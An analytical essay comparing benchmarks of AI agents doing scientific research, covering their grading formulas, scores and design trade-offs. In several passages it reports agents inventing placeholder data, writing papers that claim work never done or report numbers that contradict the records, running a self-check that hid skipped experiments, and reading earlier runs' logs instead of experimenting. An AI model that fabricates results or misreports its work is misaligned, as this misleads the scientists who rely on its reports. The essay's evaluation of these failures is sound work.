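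One task comes from a study of the gene *tcer-1* in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The researchers compared normal worms with two mutant strains, using three samples of each. They sequenced messenger RNA, which shows how active each gene is, and small RNAs, some of which silence genes. The agent must turn both sets of reads into tables of counts and compare each mutant strain with the normal worms. It then combines the two analyses to find genes whose small RNAs decreased while their messenger RNA increased.

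The output files form a dependency graph, in which arrows run from each file to the later files that depend on it. In the worm task, two branches start from the raw reads and meet in the combined analysis. Of the benchmark's 138 graded files, 56 come directly from the raw data, 44 need a second stage of analysis, and 38 need three or more stages.

For a table of counts, the grading formula is

file score = F1 for rows × F1 for columns × concordance.

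F1 measures how well two lists match. It is twice the number of shared entries divided by the total length of both lists, so an agent that returns 110 genes, 90 of them among the 100 published ones, gets 180/210, or 0.86. Concordance compares the agent's values *x* with the published values *y*:

concordance = 2*s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are the variances, and x̄ and ȳ are the means. The result is 1 only if the two sets of values agree, whereas an ordinary correlation is also 1 when one set is exactly double the other. A file passes if its score is at least 0.8, and the task score is the share of files that pass. Because a file's score is the product of the three measures, a table with 0.9 on each gets 0.73 and fails.

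Edison set the pass mark by asking experts to rate 25 files made by the model GLM 5.2. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences from the published file didn't change its main interpretation. Files with these ratings scored 0.80 on average, and Edison used that average as the pass mark. Some of these files almost certainly scored below it, so the benchmark probably fails some usable work.

Of the 13 models in the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 0.48 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 0.00. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon took first place on Edison Scientific's leaderboard with 0.523. The top ten models score between 0.460 and 0.523, which is too close for a reliable ranking. Nine of the 20 tasks have only four output files, and on those one extra file raises a model's overall score by 0.0125, more than the gap between first and second place.

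Edison Scientific also reads too much into one comparison. It cites a fruit-fly task, on which GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25, as an example of models having distinct expertise and blind spots. According to Edison's dataset description, that task has four files, so the scores differ by one file. Each model attempted each task only once, and a second attempt might have reversed the result.

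Claude Opus 5 scored low on BixBench3 mostly because of formatting errors, although refusals had seemed a possible cause. On three tasks it ignored the required file format, for example by renaming columns, and the grading program treated the renamed columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 would have scored 0.455, second to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. The penalty is partly realistic, because a biologist would probably have understood the new names, but another program expecting the original ones would have failed.

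Starting from raw reads adds steps to a task, but studies don't always go wrong at those steps. In the Alzheimer's study, the choice of statistical test made the biggest difference, and an agent given only a processed table could still face that choice. However, quality control also changed the list of genes, and an agent given a filtered table never has to decide which cells to remove.

BixBench3's data are also tidier than "raw" suggests. The agent gets a sample sheet listing which reads came from which worms, and the measurements were already good enough to support a paper.

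### Datasets too large to handle casually

The raw data for a BixBench3 task average 67 GB and range from 7 to 241 GB. Models scored an average of 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB and 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, but only 0.10 on larger ones.

The low scores on tasks above 100 GB may reflect a limit on how much data agents can handle, but they come from very few tasks. The 13 models averaged about 0.32 overall and 0.36 on tasks below 100 GB, which implies that only three of the 20 tasks exceed that size. Those three could be hard for other reasons, such as their subject. Models did worst on neuroscience and cell biology, and three tasks are too few to separate the effects of size and subject.

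The computer's limits may also have contributed. Each agent had 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and a 500 GB disk. It couldn't alter the original files and had to copy any it wanted to unpack, so unpacking a 241 GB dataset all at once could fill the disk before the analysis began. A laboratory with more storage wouldn't have this problem, but many research groups work with limited machines, and a competent analyst would process a few samples at a time and delete files no longer needed. Large datasets test this kind of planning, which is useful in a research assistant but has little to do with biology.

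### Experiments that didn't work

An experiment usually has to work reasonably well before it appears in a paper. Researchers then pick a clear image or a representative sample for the figure. Benchmarks made from papers inherit this selection, even when their files are raw.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw data from a wet lab, where scientists run experiments on biological samples. OpenAI argues that everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests made from published charts and images may miss.

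A western blot, for example, shows a protein as a dark band. If the band is missing in cells treated with a drug, the drug may have removed the protein or the blot may have failed. To tell which, biologists also check for a second protein that the cells should contain with or without the drug. If this control band is missing too, the blot provides no evidence about the drug. Published blots nearly always show the control band, so an agent could do well on published figures without ever checking for it.

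An average score can hide this weakness. If 20 of 100 experiments had failed, an agent that never suspected a failure could still get 80 right, while one that called every experiment a failure would get 20 right. A laboratory would want separate scores for failed and successful experiments, because the first agent would give it false findings and the second would make it repeat good work.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short. Because OpenAI made both models and the test, the improvement is weak evidence of how other developers' models would do.

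Failed experiments are also harder to grade than published ones. They have no published result to use as the answer key, so somebody has to decide what an ambiguous image shows, and two experienced biologists may disagree. TwinLab-Bench avoids some of this by using problems that the laboratory later explained, such as the protein reading that came from soap. Many everyday failures are never explained, because repeating the experiment is quicker than investigating.

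### How much the prompt prescribes

Edison describes the instructions in BixBench3 as a general methodological plan, but they can be very detailed. For the worm task, the prompt gives the exact settings for trimming the reads and the version numbers of the main programs. It also defines a changed gene as one with at least a twofold difference and an adjusted *p*-value below 0.05.

Edison has a good reason to name the method. The grading program compares the agent's files with one published set, so an agent that used an equally sound method could produce different numbers and fail. GeneBench-Pro's prompts can be short because its makers put evidence in the simulated data that rules out all but one method. Edison can't add such evidence to a published study.

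This makes the benchmark a test of execution. Edison acknowledges that a high score wouldn't show that an agent can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing. Many scientists choose the approach themselves and leave the programming to an agent, so execution is worth measuring. But the benchmark barely tests the ability to choose an analysis, which is part of the critics' second premise.

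Prescribing the method can even penalise good judgement. If the original Alzheimer's study were a task, the prompt would have to specify the test that wrongly treated cells from the same person as independent. An agent that followed the instruction could pass, while one that corrected the mistake would have its list of genes marked wrong. Edison's system for classifying failures would also count the correction as a "wrong method substitution". Edison accepts that its tasks inherit any errors in the source papers.

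*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, turns real wet-lab records from drug discovery and genomics into 20 tasks. (It isn't related to LAB-Bench or LABBench2.) The agent receives the records that existed when a laboratory had to choose its next step, and must commit to a choice without any hints in the prompt about what matters. A rubric of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria compares its answer with what the laboratory decided.

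GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Reilly and colleagues also gave them one-sentence hints and concluded from the results that the agents already had the necessary knowledge.

If that's right, it supports the critics' view that recognising a problem in a large record is different from knowing what to do once someone has pointed it out. A written question would usually include the hint. But a hint can help either by directing attention to evidence the agent overlooked or by narrowing the choice so much that the agent needs little knowledge to finish. A fairer test would compare the useful hint with an equally specific hint about an irrelevant part of the record.

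Because the rubric is an answer key taken from one group of scientists, an agent can lose credit for proposing a different experiment that may be just as informative as the one the laboratory chose, or better. Having many criteria reduces this problem, since an agent can earn credit for the parts of its plan that match, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory made a good decision. Gamow Labs also reworked tasks that an AI solver passed too easily, so the scores don't show how well agents would make typical day-to-day decisions.

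### Supplying the source or leaving it to be found

Nearly all the comparisons so far are between benchmarks that differ in several ways at once. LABBench2 allows a cleaner comparison, because Laurent and colleagues asked the same 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables under different conditions. In one version, the model receives an image of the figure or table. In another, it receives the whole paper and has to find the right figure or table. In the last, it receives only the question and has to find the paper too.

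Scores for both figures and tables fell from the first version to the second and again to the third. Models read an image well when they were given it, but did substantially worse when they had to find the paper. The subject and the correct answer stayed the same, so harder biology can't explain the fall. Laurent and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer agents may be better at searching.

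A simple model shows why the comparison is useful:

chance of a right answer = P(finds the paper) × P(finds the figure in it) × P(reads the figure correctly)

Suppose an agent's chances of succeeding at the three steps are 60%, 85% and 90%. It would score 90% if given the image, about 77% if given only the paper and about 46% if given neither. Someone who saw only the 46% score might conclude that the agent couldn't read figures, and try to improve the wrong skill.

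Questions about DNA sequences follow a similar pattern. Models did only slightly better when the sequence was in the prompt than when it was in a separate file. On cloning problems, where sequences often ran to 3,000 letters or more, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro even seemed to do better with files if they could use tools. Models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence from a database. Having to find the data therefore adds much more difficulty than having to read it from a file.

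Web search and running code helped with some of these tasks much more than others. Search made it easier to find papers, patents and clinical trials, and tools nearly eliminated the differences between models on sequence problems. But models still struggled with supplementary files and specialised databases. A search engine can lead an agent to the right database without helping it choose between several records with similar names.

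Supplying the data source makes some tasks more realistic and others less, depending on the job. A biologist who has run a new experiment already has the measurements, so making an agent search for them would be artificial. But the same biologist may need a reference genome or an earlier dataset for comparison, and finding it is then part of the work.

If a benchmark is based on published studies, an agent with unrestricted internet access could download the answers. For BixBench3, Edison allowed agents to install standard software freely and had a language model decide on other requests. It could approve manuals and reference genomes, but not the source paper or its processed results. This restriction protects the answers but makes the task less realistic, because a scientist repeating the study would start by reading the paper. It also doesn't stop a model from remembering the paper, although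 reproducing a table with thousands of exact values from memory would be difficult.

The software around the model matters too. Edison gave every model the same five basic tools, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the models. Gamow Labs ran each model in its developer's own agent, which is closer to what a laboratory would use but makes the source of an advantage harder to identify. In both cases the tools are supposed to work, whereas *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of ten bioinformatics tasks, also alters the input data or the tools and checks whether the agent's results hold up.

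### Working for hours

An average attempt at a BixBench3 task took 6.8 hours, cost $43 and used 102 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The longest attempts reached the 24-hour limit, and the most expensive cost $525.

Running time is a poor measure of how much thinking a task requires, because an agent may spend hours waiting for software to process the reads. On Gamow Labs' test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost identical scores, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took about 35. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results on BixBench3 either. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $129 per task and scored 0.248, while the newer GPT-6 Luna cost $1.18 and scored 0.369.

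The number of steps that depend on each other is a better measure. Edison announced that performance generally declined as the analysis progressed, from an average of 0.30 for files made directly from the raw data to 0.24 for those needing at least three stages. The announcement omits the second-stage figure, which is 0.44 in the full paper, so scores rose before they fell.

The second stage did no worse than the first, although it should have if errors simply accumulated. This may be because some errors cancel out. If an agent's counts are all 20% too high, the table of counts may fail, but the ratio between mutant and normal worms will still be right. In later files, however, small errors can often have large effects. For example, a list of genes whose activity changed at least twofold in both mutant strains depends on a strict cutoff, so a tiny error can remove a gene that changed by a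 factor of 2.01.

The mix of tasks also differs between stages, so one difficult study with many late-stage files could lower the last stage's average. Edison found a significant decline at greater depths for six of the 13 models, but its test compared individual files, and files from the same task tend to pass or fail together. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that long analyses are harder for agents. A more informative measure would be how often a late file passes when all the files it depends on have passed.

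The records of failed attempts show more clearly what goes wrong in long runs. Edison had GPT-5.5 review each attempt and label it with up to ten kinds of failure. In the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts, stopping too early was about twice as common as in attempts overall, and repeating a failing command without diagnosing the problem was 2.2 times as common. In the highest-scoring quarter, only one of 65 attempts stopped early and none kept repeating a failing command. In poor attempts, it was also more common that the agent couldn't install software or left out samples.

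Agents used the required method with the wrong settings less often in the worst attempts, probably because they have to get fairly far into an analysis before they can make that mistake.

Models with more failure labels had much lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92. Part of this correlation arises because GPT-5.5 saw the grades while choosing the labels, and a reviewer who knows that an attempt failed will look harder for a reason. The descriptions of early stopping and repeated commands are more trustworthy because anyone can check them against the log.

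The most worrying failure is placeholder data. Some agents filled a required file with invented, empty or formula-generated values instead of results from the real data. The label covers agents that did this openly as well as those that did it to hide an unfinished analysis. Hidden placeholders are more serious because plausible invented numbers look like measured ones and could end up in a paper. BixBench3 can catch invented values by comparing them with the published ones, but a laboratory analyzing new data has no published values to check against.

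Edison also required each agent to write a methods file listing any failed commands, skipped steps and substitutions. It would be useful to know how often agents that used placeholders recorded them there, because that would be a better measure of whether a scientist could trust the agent than the share of files that passed.

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. Running 13 models once on each of 20 tasks costs about $11,000 at the average price, and running them five times would cost about $56,000. With only one attempt, we can't distinguish a model that usually completes an analysis from one that succeeded by chance. Anthropic's five attempts at each BioMysteryBench question showed how large the difference between the two can be. Benchmark makers could run a shorter task many more times for the same money, so they have to choose between making each attempt more realistic and measuring performance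 more precisely.

### Tasks that researchers chose

A task can use raw data and run for hours but still be one that no scientist would want to hand over to an agent. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, therefore asks scientists to contribute workflows from their own research. Its first release has 70 tasks, 19 of them in the life sciences. The others cover the physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, which makes this one of the few benchmarks that extend the argument beyond biology. They include image reconstruction, sensor calibration and simulation. A few involve proving theorems, which needs no experimental data. Each task has its own tests, which check the files that the agent produces.

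Researchers submitted 920 task proposals, and reviewers approved 464. Contributors then submitted 386 finished tasks, and 70 passed further checks by scientists and technical reviewers. Reviewers wanted scientifically sound tasks that a program could grade, and they rejected those that leading AI systems could already solve easily.

Claude Opus 5 came first at release, solving an average of 30.0% of the tasks over three attempts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. The order of the top two is uncertain because the benchmark has 70 tasks, and the choice of tasks alone gives a 30% score a margin of error of up to about 11 points. OpenAI later featured the benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and called the new model state of the art in science, so 30% is probably no longer the best score.

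Agents that score 30% may be able to do more than 30% of scientists' computing, because reviewers rejected tasks that were too easy. If half of all useful workflows were easy for agents and reviewers had removed them all, an agent that solved 30% of the rest could do 65% of the total. Nobody knows what share of workflows are easy, because the figures for rejected proposals don't separate tasks that were too easy from those that were badly specified. Filtering for difficulty keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how much work a laboratory could delegate today.

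Kimi K3 scored 0.470 on BixBench3, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.480, but solved only 7.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science. Kimi K3 may be better at following a detailed plan than making one. But the benchmarks also differ in subject, in how hard their makers tried to remove easy tasks, and in the software that runs the models, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison alone.

No benchmark here is the most realistic in every respect, and realism can make a benchmark harder to use. A real study with a free choice of method is hard to grade, and a long task is expensive to repeat. A laboratory should look for a test that realistically represents the part of the work it wants to delegate.

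| Design choice | Example | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sequencing files | BixBench3 | Covers the analysis from the first step | Much of the work is running standard software |
| Very large datasets | BixBench3 | Tests planning of memory and storage | Scores depend partly on the computer |
| Failed and ambiguous experiments | BioBasicsBench | Tests whether an agent doubts bad data | Experts may disagree on the right answer |
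| Detailed instructions | BixBench3 | A program can grade every file | The agent doesn't choose the analysis |
| No guidance on what matters | Gamow Labs' LabBench | The agent has to find the problem itself | The answer key is one laboratory's decision |
| Source left to be found | LABBench2 | Includes searching as well as reading | Failures are hard to explain without the easier versions |
| Runs of many hours | BixBench3 | Shows whether agents recover from errors | Repeated attempts cost too much |
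| Workflows from researchers | Terminal-Bench-Science | Covers work that scientists want done | Removing easy tasks distorts the score |

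## Recovering a known finding and making a new one

Even a large, messy set of raw data can come from a study that worked. The researchers chose a question worth asking, collected measurements that could answer it and published the answer. An agent given those measurements can safely assume that they contain a finding. Critics therefore object that even a realistic task with a known answer tests the recovery of a known finding rather than the discovery of a new one. The BAISBench paper acknowledges this limit in its own questions.

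A benchmark that assumes there is something to find can miss an agent's false discoveries. Suppose a laboratory has 100 datasets and only 20 contain a real effect. An agent finds 16 of the 20, but also reports a false effect in half of the other 80. Only 29% of the 56 effects it reports are real. A benchmark that used only the 20 datasets with a real effect would score this agent at 80%.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the work someone else has already done. In BixBench3, the agent gets the question, the data and much of the method, and has to reproduce the analysis. Other benchmarks leave out the method, so the agent has to work out how to reach the published result. If the agent can also choose experiments, its choices determine what data it will have. If nobody has answered the question yet, there is no known answer to grade the agent's answer against.

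| Ability | What the agent receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an analysis | Question, data and method | How to carry out the method |
| Reaching a known finding | Question and usually the data | The method and the conclusion |
| Choosing the next experiment | Earlier results, or a system to experiment on | Which measurements to make |
| Finding something new | At most a direction to pursue | A conclusion nobody has reached |

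### Known findings without the route

Research on the behaviour of language models suits this kind of test because an agent can run a new experiment within hours and without a laboratory. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from each of 30 recent conference papers, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end, and lowest when it is in the middle.

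A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and checks which match. The score is F1, the measure of overlap that BixBench3 uses for lists of genes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best of four agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7. Its results varied a lot between attempts. On one task it averaged 66.7 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect attempts and one complete failure would give. Wang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in August 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

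Most of the errors came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, and fewer from writing or running code. One paper tested whether a patient's race affects the predictions that language models make from medical notes. Its researchers first removed every indication of race from the notes, then added a single label and compared the predictions. The agents may well have known what a controlled comparison is, but all four skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Two of them scored zero on this task, and none scored above 34.2.

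The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *ResearchClawBench* (2026) extends the idea to ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. In each of its 40 tasks, the agent gets raw data and related papers, but not the paper that first analysed the data, and has to write a full research report. Experts turned the hidden paper's main results into weighted criteria for grading the report. A report scores 50 if it matches the paper and higher if its evidence is stronger. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5.

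One task is to estimate how closely a quantum computer's output matches the ideal output. The agent that did best on it found the main trend, that the match gets worse as the computation gets longer. But it left out most of the paper's checks and the model that explains the errors, and scored 27.45.

One of the largest groups of failures in *ResearchClawBench* is "experiment design mismatch", which covers any protocol, baseline or validation that differs from the paper's. Some of these differences are surely mistakes, but others may be defensible choices of the kind human analysts also disagree on. The low average therefore reflects a mixture of poor analyses and sound ones that differ from the paper's, and nobody has measured the proportions.

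Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *TruthInsightBench* by grading the evidence behind whatever the agent claims. They used 40 published studies and checked that the supplied data support at least two main results of each. The agent gets the data and a neutral research goal, and a judge model then marks each of the agent's claims on 29 items worth 100 points in total. Evidence that a reader can trace from the data to the claim is worth 45 points, robustness and control tests 15 each, holding up in independent data and novelty 10 each, and falsifiability 5.

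If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the agent's two best claims, then

task score = 0.60*S*₁ + 0.20*S*₂ + bonuses − penalty.

The agent can earn up to 10 bonus points for making several claims of reasonable quality, and up to 10 more for matching the two hidden results. It loses points for claims that its own analysis contradicts.

Four agent programs, all running the same mid-range model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned 78–81% of the points for traceable evidence, but only 11–16% for control tests and 9–14% for robustness. They almost never checked a claim on independent data. In one chemistry task, the measurements contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect. An agent can test whether the spikes are an artefact by interpolating the data differently, but these agents rarely ran checks of this kind.

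The scores also show that the agents recovered a good part of the published results. Their two best claims earned only 43 to 45 of a possible 80 points, so roughly 15 points came from the bonuses. At most 10 of those can be for the number of claims, which means each agent must have averaged at least 4.7 of the 10 points for matching the hidden results. This is good evidence for the critics' objection, because an agent can reach a published result without doing the tests that would justify believing it.

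In Yang and colleagues' study, the agents earned 83–87% of the points for novelty, but this doesn't mean they found anything new. The judge compares each claim with literature published before the original study, so a rediscovered result can count as novel. Yang and colleagues also report only one run per task, with the model's reasoning switched off, and nobody has yet compared the judge's marks with those of experts. Stronger models might run more of the missing checks.

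### Experiments in simulated worlds

An agent with a fixed dataset can't request new measurements. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dataset with a simulator. Its benchmark, SciGym, uses published mathematical models of biological processes such as cell signalling. The agent gets a coded list of the molecules but not the reactions between them. In up to 20 rounds, it can set the starting concentrations, see how every concentration changes over time, and analyse the results with its own code. It then submits the reactions it thinks are taking place.

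When an enzyme turns molecule S into product P, S falls as P rises, so the agent can easily connect the two. The enzyme isn't used up, so its concentration stays the same, and the agent can discover its role only by repeating the experiment with more or less of it. SciGym calls such a molecule a modifier.

Duan and colleagues tested six models from late 2024 and early 2025 on 137 small systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.34 for finding the reactions, but its F1 fell to 0.18 when it also had to name the right modifiers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the concentrations fairly well in systems with two reactions, with an error of about 0.1, but the error rose to 0.55 in systems with ten. Predictions from the proposed reactions were also less accurate when the starting concentrations changed, which suggests that the models had partly fitted the particular experiments they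 ran.

The simulations have no measurement noise, so an agent never has to repeat an experiment to find out whether a result was luck. In some systems, changing the starting concentrations can't reveal every reaction, so a perfect score may be impossible.

SciGym's reactions come from published work, so a model that recognises a familiar pathway could guess some of them. The British research funding agency ARIA prevented this by inventing the laws. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. An agent can use three to six simulated instruments for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory.

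GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. These results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or slightly extend rules from their training data, at least for rules simple enough to build into a small simulation.

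The scoring was generous, however. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), each model had three attempts per world and kept its best score. A model that finds all the rules in 40% of its attempts has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three. The scoring also didn't penalize false rules, so a model that reported three true rules and two false ones scored the same as one that reported only the three true ones. Rowstron and Chadha want to add a penalty. They also had to separate the runs after some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments.

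### Predicting a result and explaining it

Scientists who choose their own experiments usually want to explain a phenomenon as well as predict it. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can do both on 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, in fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. The agent experiments in a simulator or on a computer model for up to four hours, then submits a description of the mechanism it has found and a program that uses that mechanism to make predictions.

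Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47.4% for the accuracy of their predictions, almost the same as the 48.8% for the best solutions scientists have found. Geng and colleagues also wrote 306 yes-or-no questions with domain experts to test whether a mechanism gives scientific insight. One question is whether it explains why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. On these questions, the scientists' solutions scored 69.7%, Fable 5.1 scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.4%.

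The comparison favours the scientists, because many of the questions came from insights in their own papers. They also weren't limited to four hours. But between 10 and 17 of the 26 mechanisms, depending on the agent, broke a basic assumption of the field. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of the connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted values as an explanation.

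Geng and colleagues also gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance for two of the problems, which raised the insight part of its score by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. Fable 5.1 could evidently find more when it was told what to look for. The critics' objection is based on this difference, because most benchmarks tell the agent which question to answer.

### Choosing the next experiment in a real laboratory

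Gamow Labs' LabBench uses records from real laboratories instead of a simulator, and the best agents met about 41% of its criteria. Reilly and colleagues found that the five agents met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something is, but only 21% of those that involved choosing, committing to or ranking options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Most of the failures that Wan and Zhu examined in TwinLab-Bench also came from poor experimental decisions.

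To find out whether the models lacked knowledge, Reilly and colleagues picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each. It got all five right. Each hinted task was run only once, and the model might have got some right on a second attempt without a hint. But even if it had a 30% chance of getting each one right without a hint, it would get all five right only about 0.2% of the time, so the hints almost certainly helped.

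In one of these tasks, a laboratory had compared four compounds that kill cells. One of them strongly activated NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes in response to stress, but nobody had tested whether this activation contributed to the cells' death. Four of the five agents proposed that test but ranked it second. With the hint to "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%.

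This supports the claim that the model already had the biological knowledge. But the agents had usually thought of the right experiment, so the hint came close to telling the model how to rank it. In another task, the hint corrected the central decision but raised the total score only from 35% to 40%. Gamow Labs sells tasks like these to AI developers, which gives it an interest in showing that models have this weakness and could overcome it.

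One advantage of a simulator over a real laboratory's records is that its makers can run the alternative experiments and see which would have been most informative.

### Open research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that nobody has published yet. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful follow-up would have to show. One follow-up is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its result becomes wrong. The agent gets the original paper, its code and data, and the scientist's list. It has no time limit and can search the internet.

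Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. More worryingly, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 submissions, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. Many had several of these faults. Six of the nine agents never passed the integrity check. The newer models did much better, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers.

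Some false claims came from poor checking. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program meant to run them. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first program. The check reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and the agent never compared the list with its original plan.

The score of zero exaggerates how far the agents are from doing useful research, because a single missed requirement fails the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the requirements specific to each project. If a project had 20 independent requirements and an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. With a threshold of 90% instead of 100%, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's success conditions on 4 of its 15 papers. Many of the failures were for missing records,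 such as a dated plan written before the experiments. These records help readers trust a result, but the result could still be correct without them.

Nobody knows what score a good human team would get. Some of the conditions may be impossible to meet, because a scientist who asks for a more efficient method can't be sure that one exists. Lee and colleagues criticise agents for writing up a shortfall instead of trying another approach, but if no approach works, the agent is right to report the failure honestly.

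The benchmark also leaves out part of what the critics mean by discovery. A scientist chose each research direction, and all the projects are computational, so the agents never had to collect new laboratory measurements.

### How to grade a new claim

AI judges are the cheapest way to grade a claim that has no answer key. Lee and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-6 Astra, by having the original papers' authors each review three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the authors' verdicts on whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. But if most of these verdicts were negative, a judge that rejected everything would have done nearly as well.

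The judge was much less reliable on scientific quality and impact. The authors made 73 criticisms on these points. The scoring criteria covered 55 of them, and the judge agreed with the authors on 35, or 48% of the total. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the top-scoring agent in the main test, so it may have given itself credit for habits that another judge would have marked down.

Grading against a clear list of conditions makes an AI judge more reliable, but limits which discoveries can earn credit. In EurekaBench, an agent earns points for a true and important finding only if one of the 306 questions covers it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that their AI judges were sometimes too generous. An expert in nuclear fusion thought Fable 5.1's work on one problem was the best of the submissions, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

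Experts can recognise an unexpected finding, but their time is expensive and they can miss errors too. Reviewers accepted the original Alzheimer's analysis even though it treated cells from the same person as independent. Much like an AI judge, an expert who reads only the finished report has to rerun the analysis to find this kind of mistake.

Suppose a judge reviews the 56 effects the agent reported in the earlier example and accepts 12 of the 16 real ones and 10 of the 40 false ones. The laboratory now has 22 claims to test instead of 56, and 55% of them are real instead of 29%. That would save a lot of work but lose four real effects. If the laboratory relied on the judge without further tests, almost half of the claims it accepted would be false.

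For many claims, the next step is an experiment that would turn out differently if the claim were false. The fish-oil trial was such a test of Swanson's hypothesis, which he had drawn entirely from published papers. These experiments are slow, and a laboratory that reuses its samples or equipment may repeat its own error. Replication by another team, as in the later studies of the metformin variant, gives better evidence but can take years. Murphy and colleagues published their reanalysis of the Alzheimer's data four years after the original paper, and developers replace a model many times in four years.

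New findings are easier to check in mathematics, because a program can check a proof. Empirical research has no equivalent, but a benchmark could hold back part of the data. Yang and colleagues plan tasks in which the agent must record its claim and how it would test it before seeing the rest. In the Alzheimer's study, an agent could analyse data from 24 of the 48 people and then test its claims on the other 24. Genes that stood out only because of a few unusual patients would probably not stand out in the second group. This method needs no answer key and gives credit for findings that the original researchers missed. It wouldn't catch an error that affects both halves, for example if the laboratory had stored samples from patients and controls differently. Yang and colleagues accept that a real discovery would still need new experiments and independent teams.

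### The case for testing recovery

Defenders of recovery tests reply that an agent must find known effects before anyone can trust it to find unknown ones, and that only known effects are quick to score. The second point is hard to dispute. In *TruthInsightBench*, the four agents made 630 claims on 40 datasets, not counting repeats within a report. If a laboratory needed two weeks to check each claim, checking them all one at a time would take about 24 years.

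The claim that recovery is necessary is mostly right. An agent that misses a published effect will probably also miss an unpublished one of the same size in similar data. But this holds only if the published effect is real, which is doubtful for most of the neuron genes in the original Alzheimer's paper.

Recovery tests could also punish agents for valid findings that aren't in the answer key. In FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues found that only 4.5% to 10.9% of the claims the grader had marked wrong, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Nobody tested whether these alternatives were true. Most of the other claims contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question, so the low scores in FIRE-Bench are not mainly due to unrewarded discoveries. The problem may grow as agents improve, because they will make fewer plain errors and alternatives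 will make up a larger share of the claims marked wrong.

Benchmark makers can remove one of the main weaknesses of recovery tests with little extra work by including datasets with no real effect. They could shuffle the labels of patients and controls, as Murphy and colleagues did, and count how often an agent still reports a difference. The agent that found 16 of 20 real effects would report a false one in about half of these datasets, which would make its 80% score less impressive.
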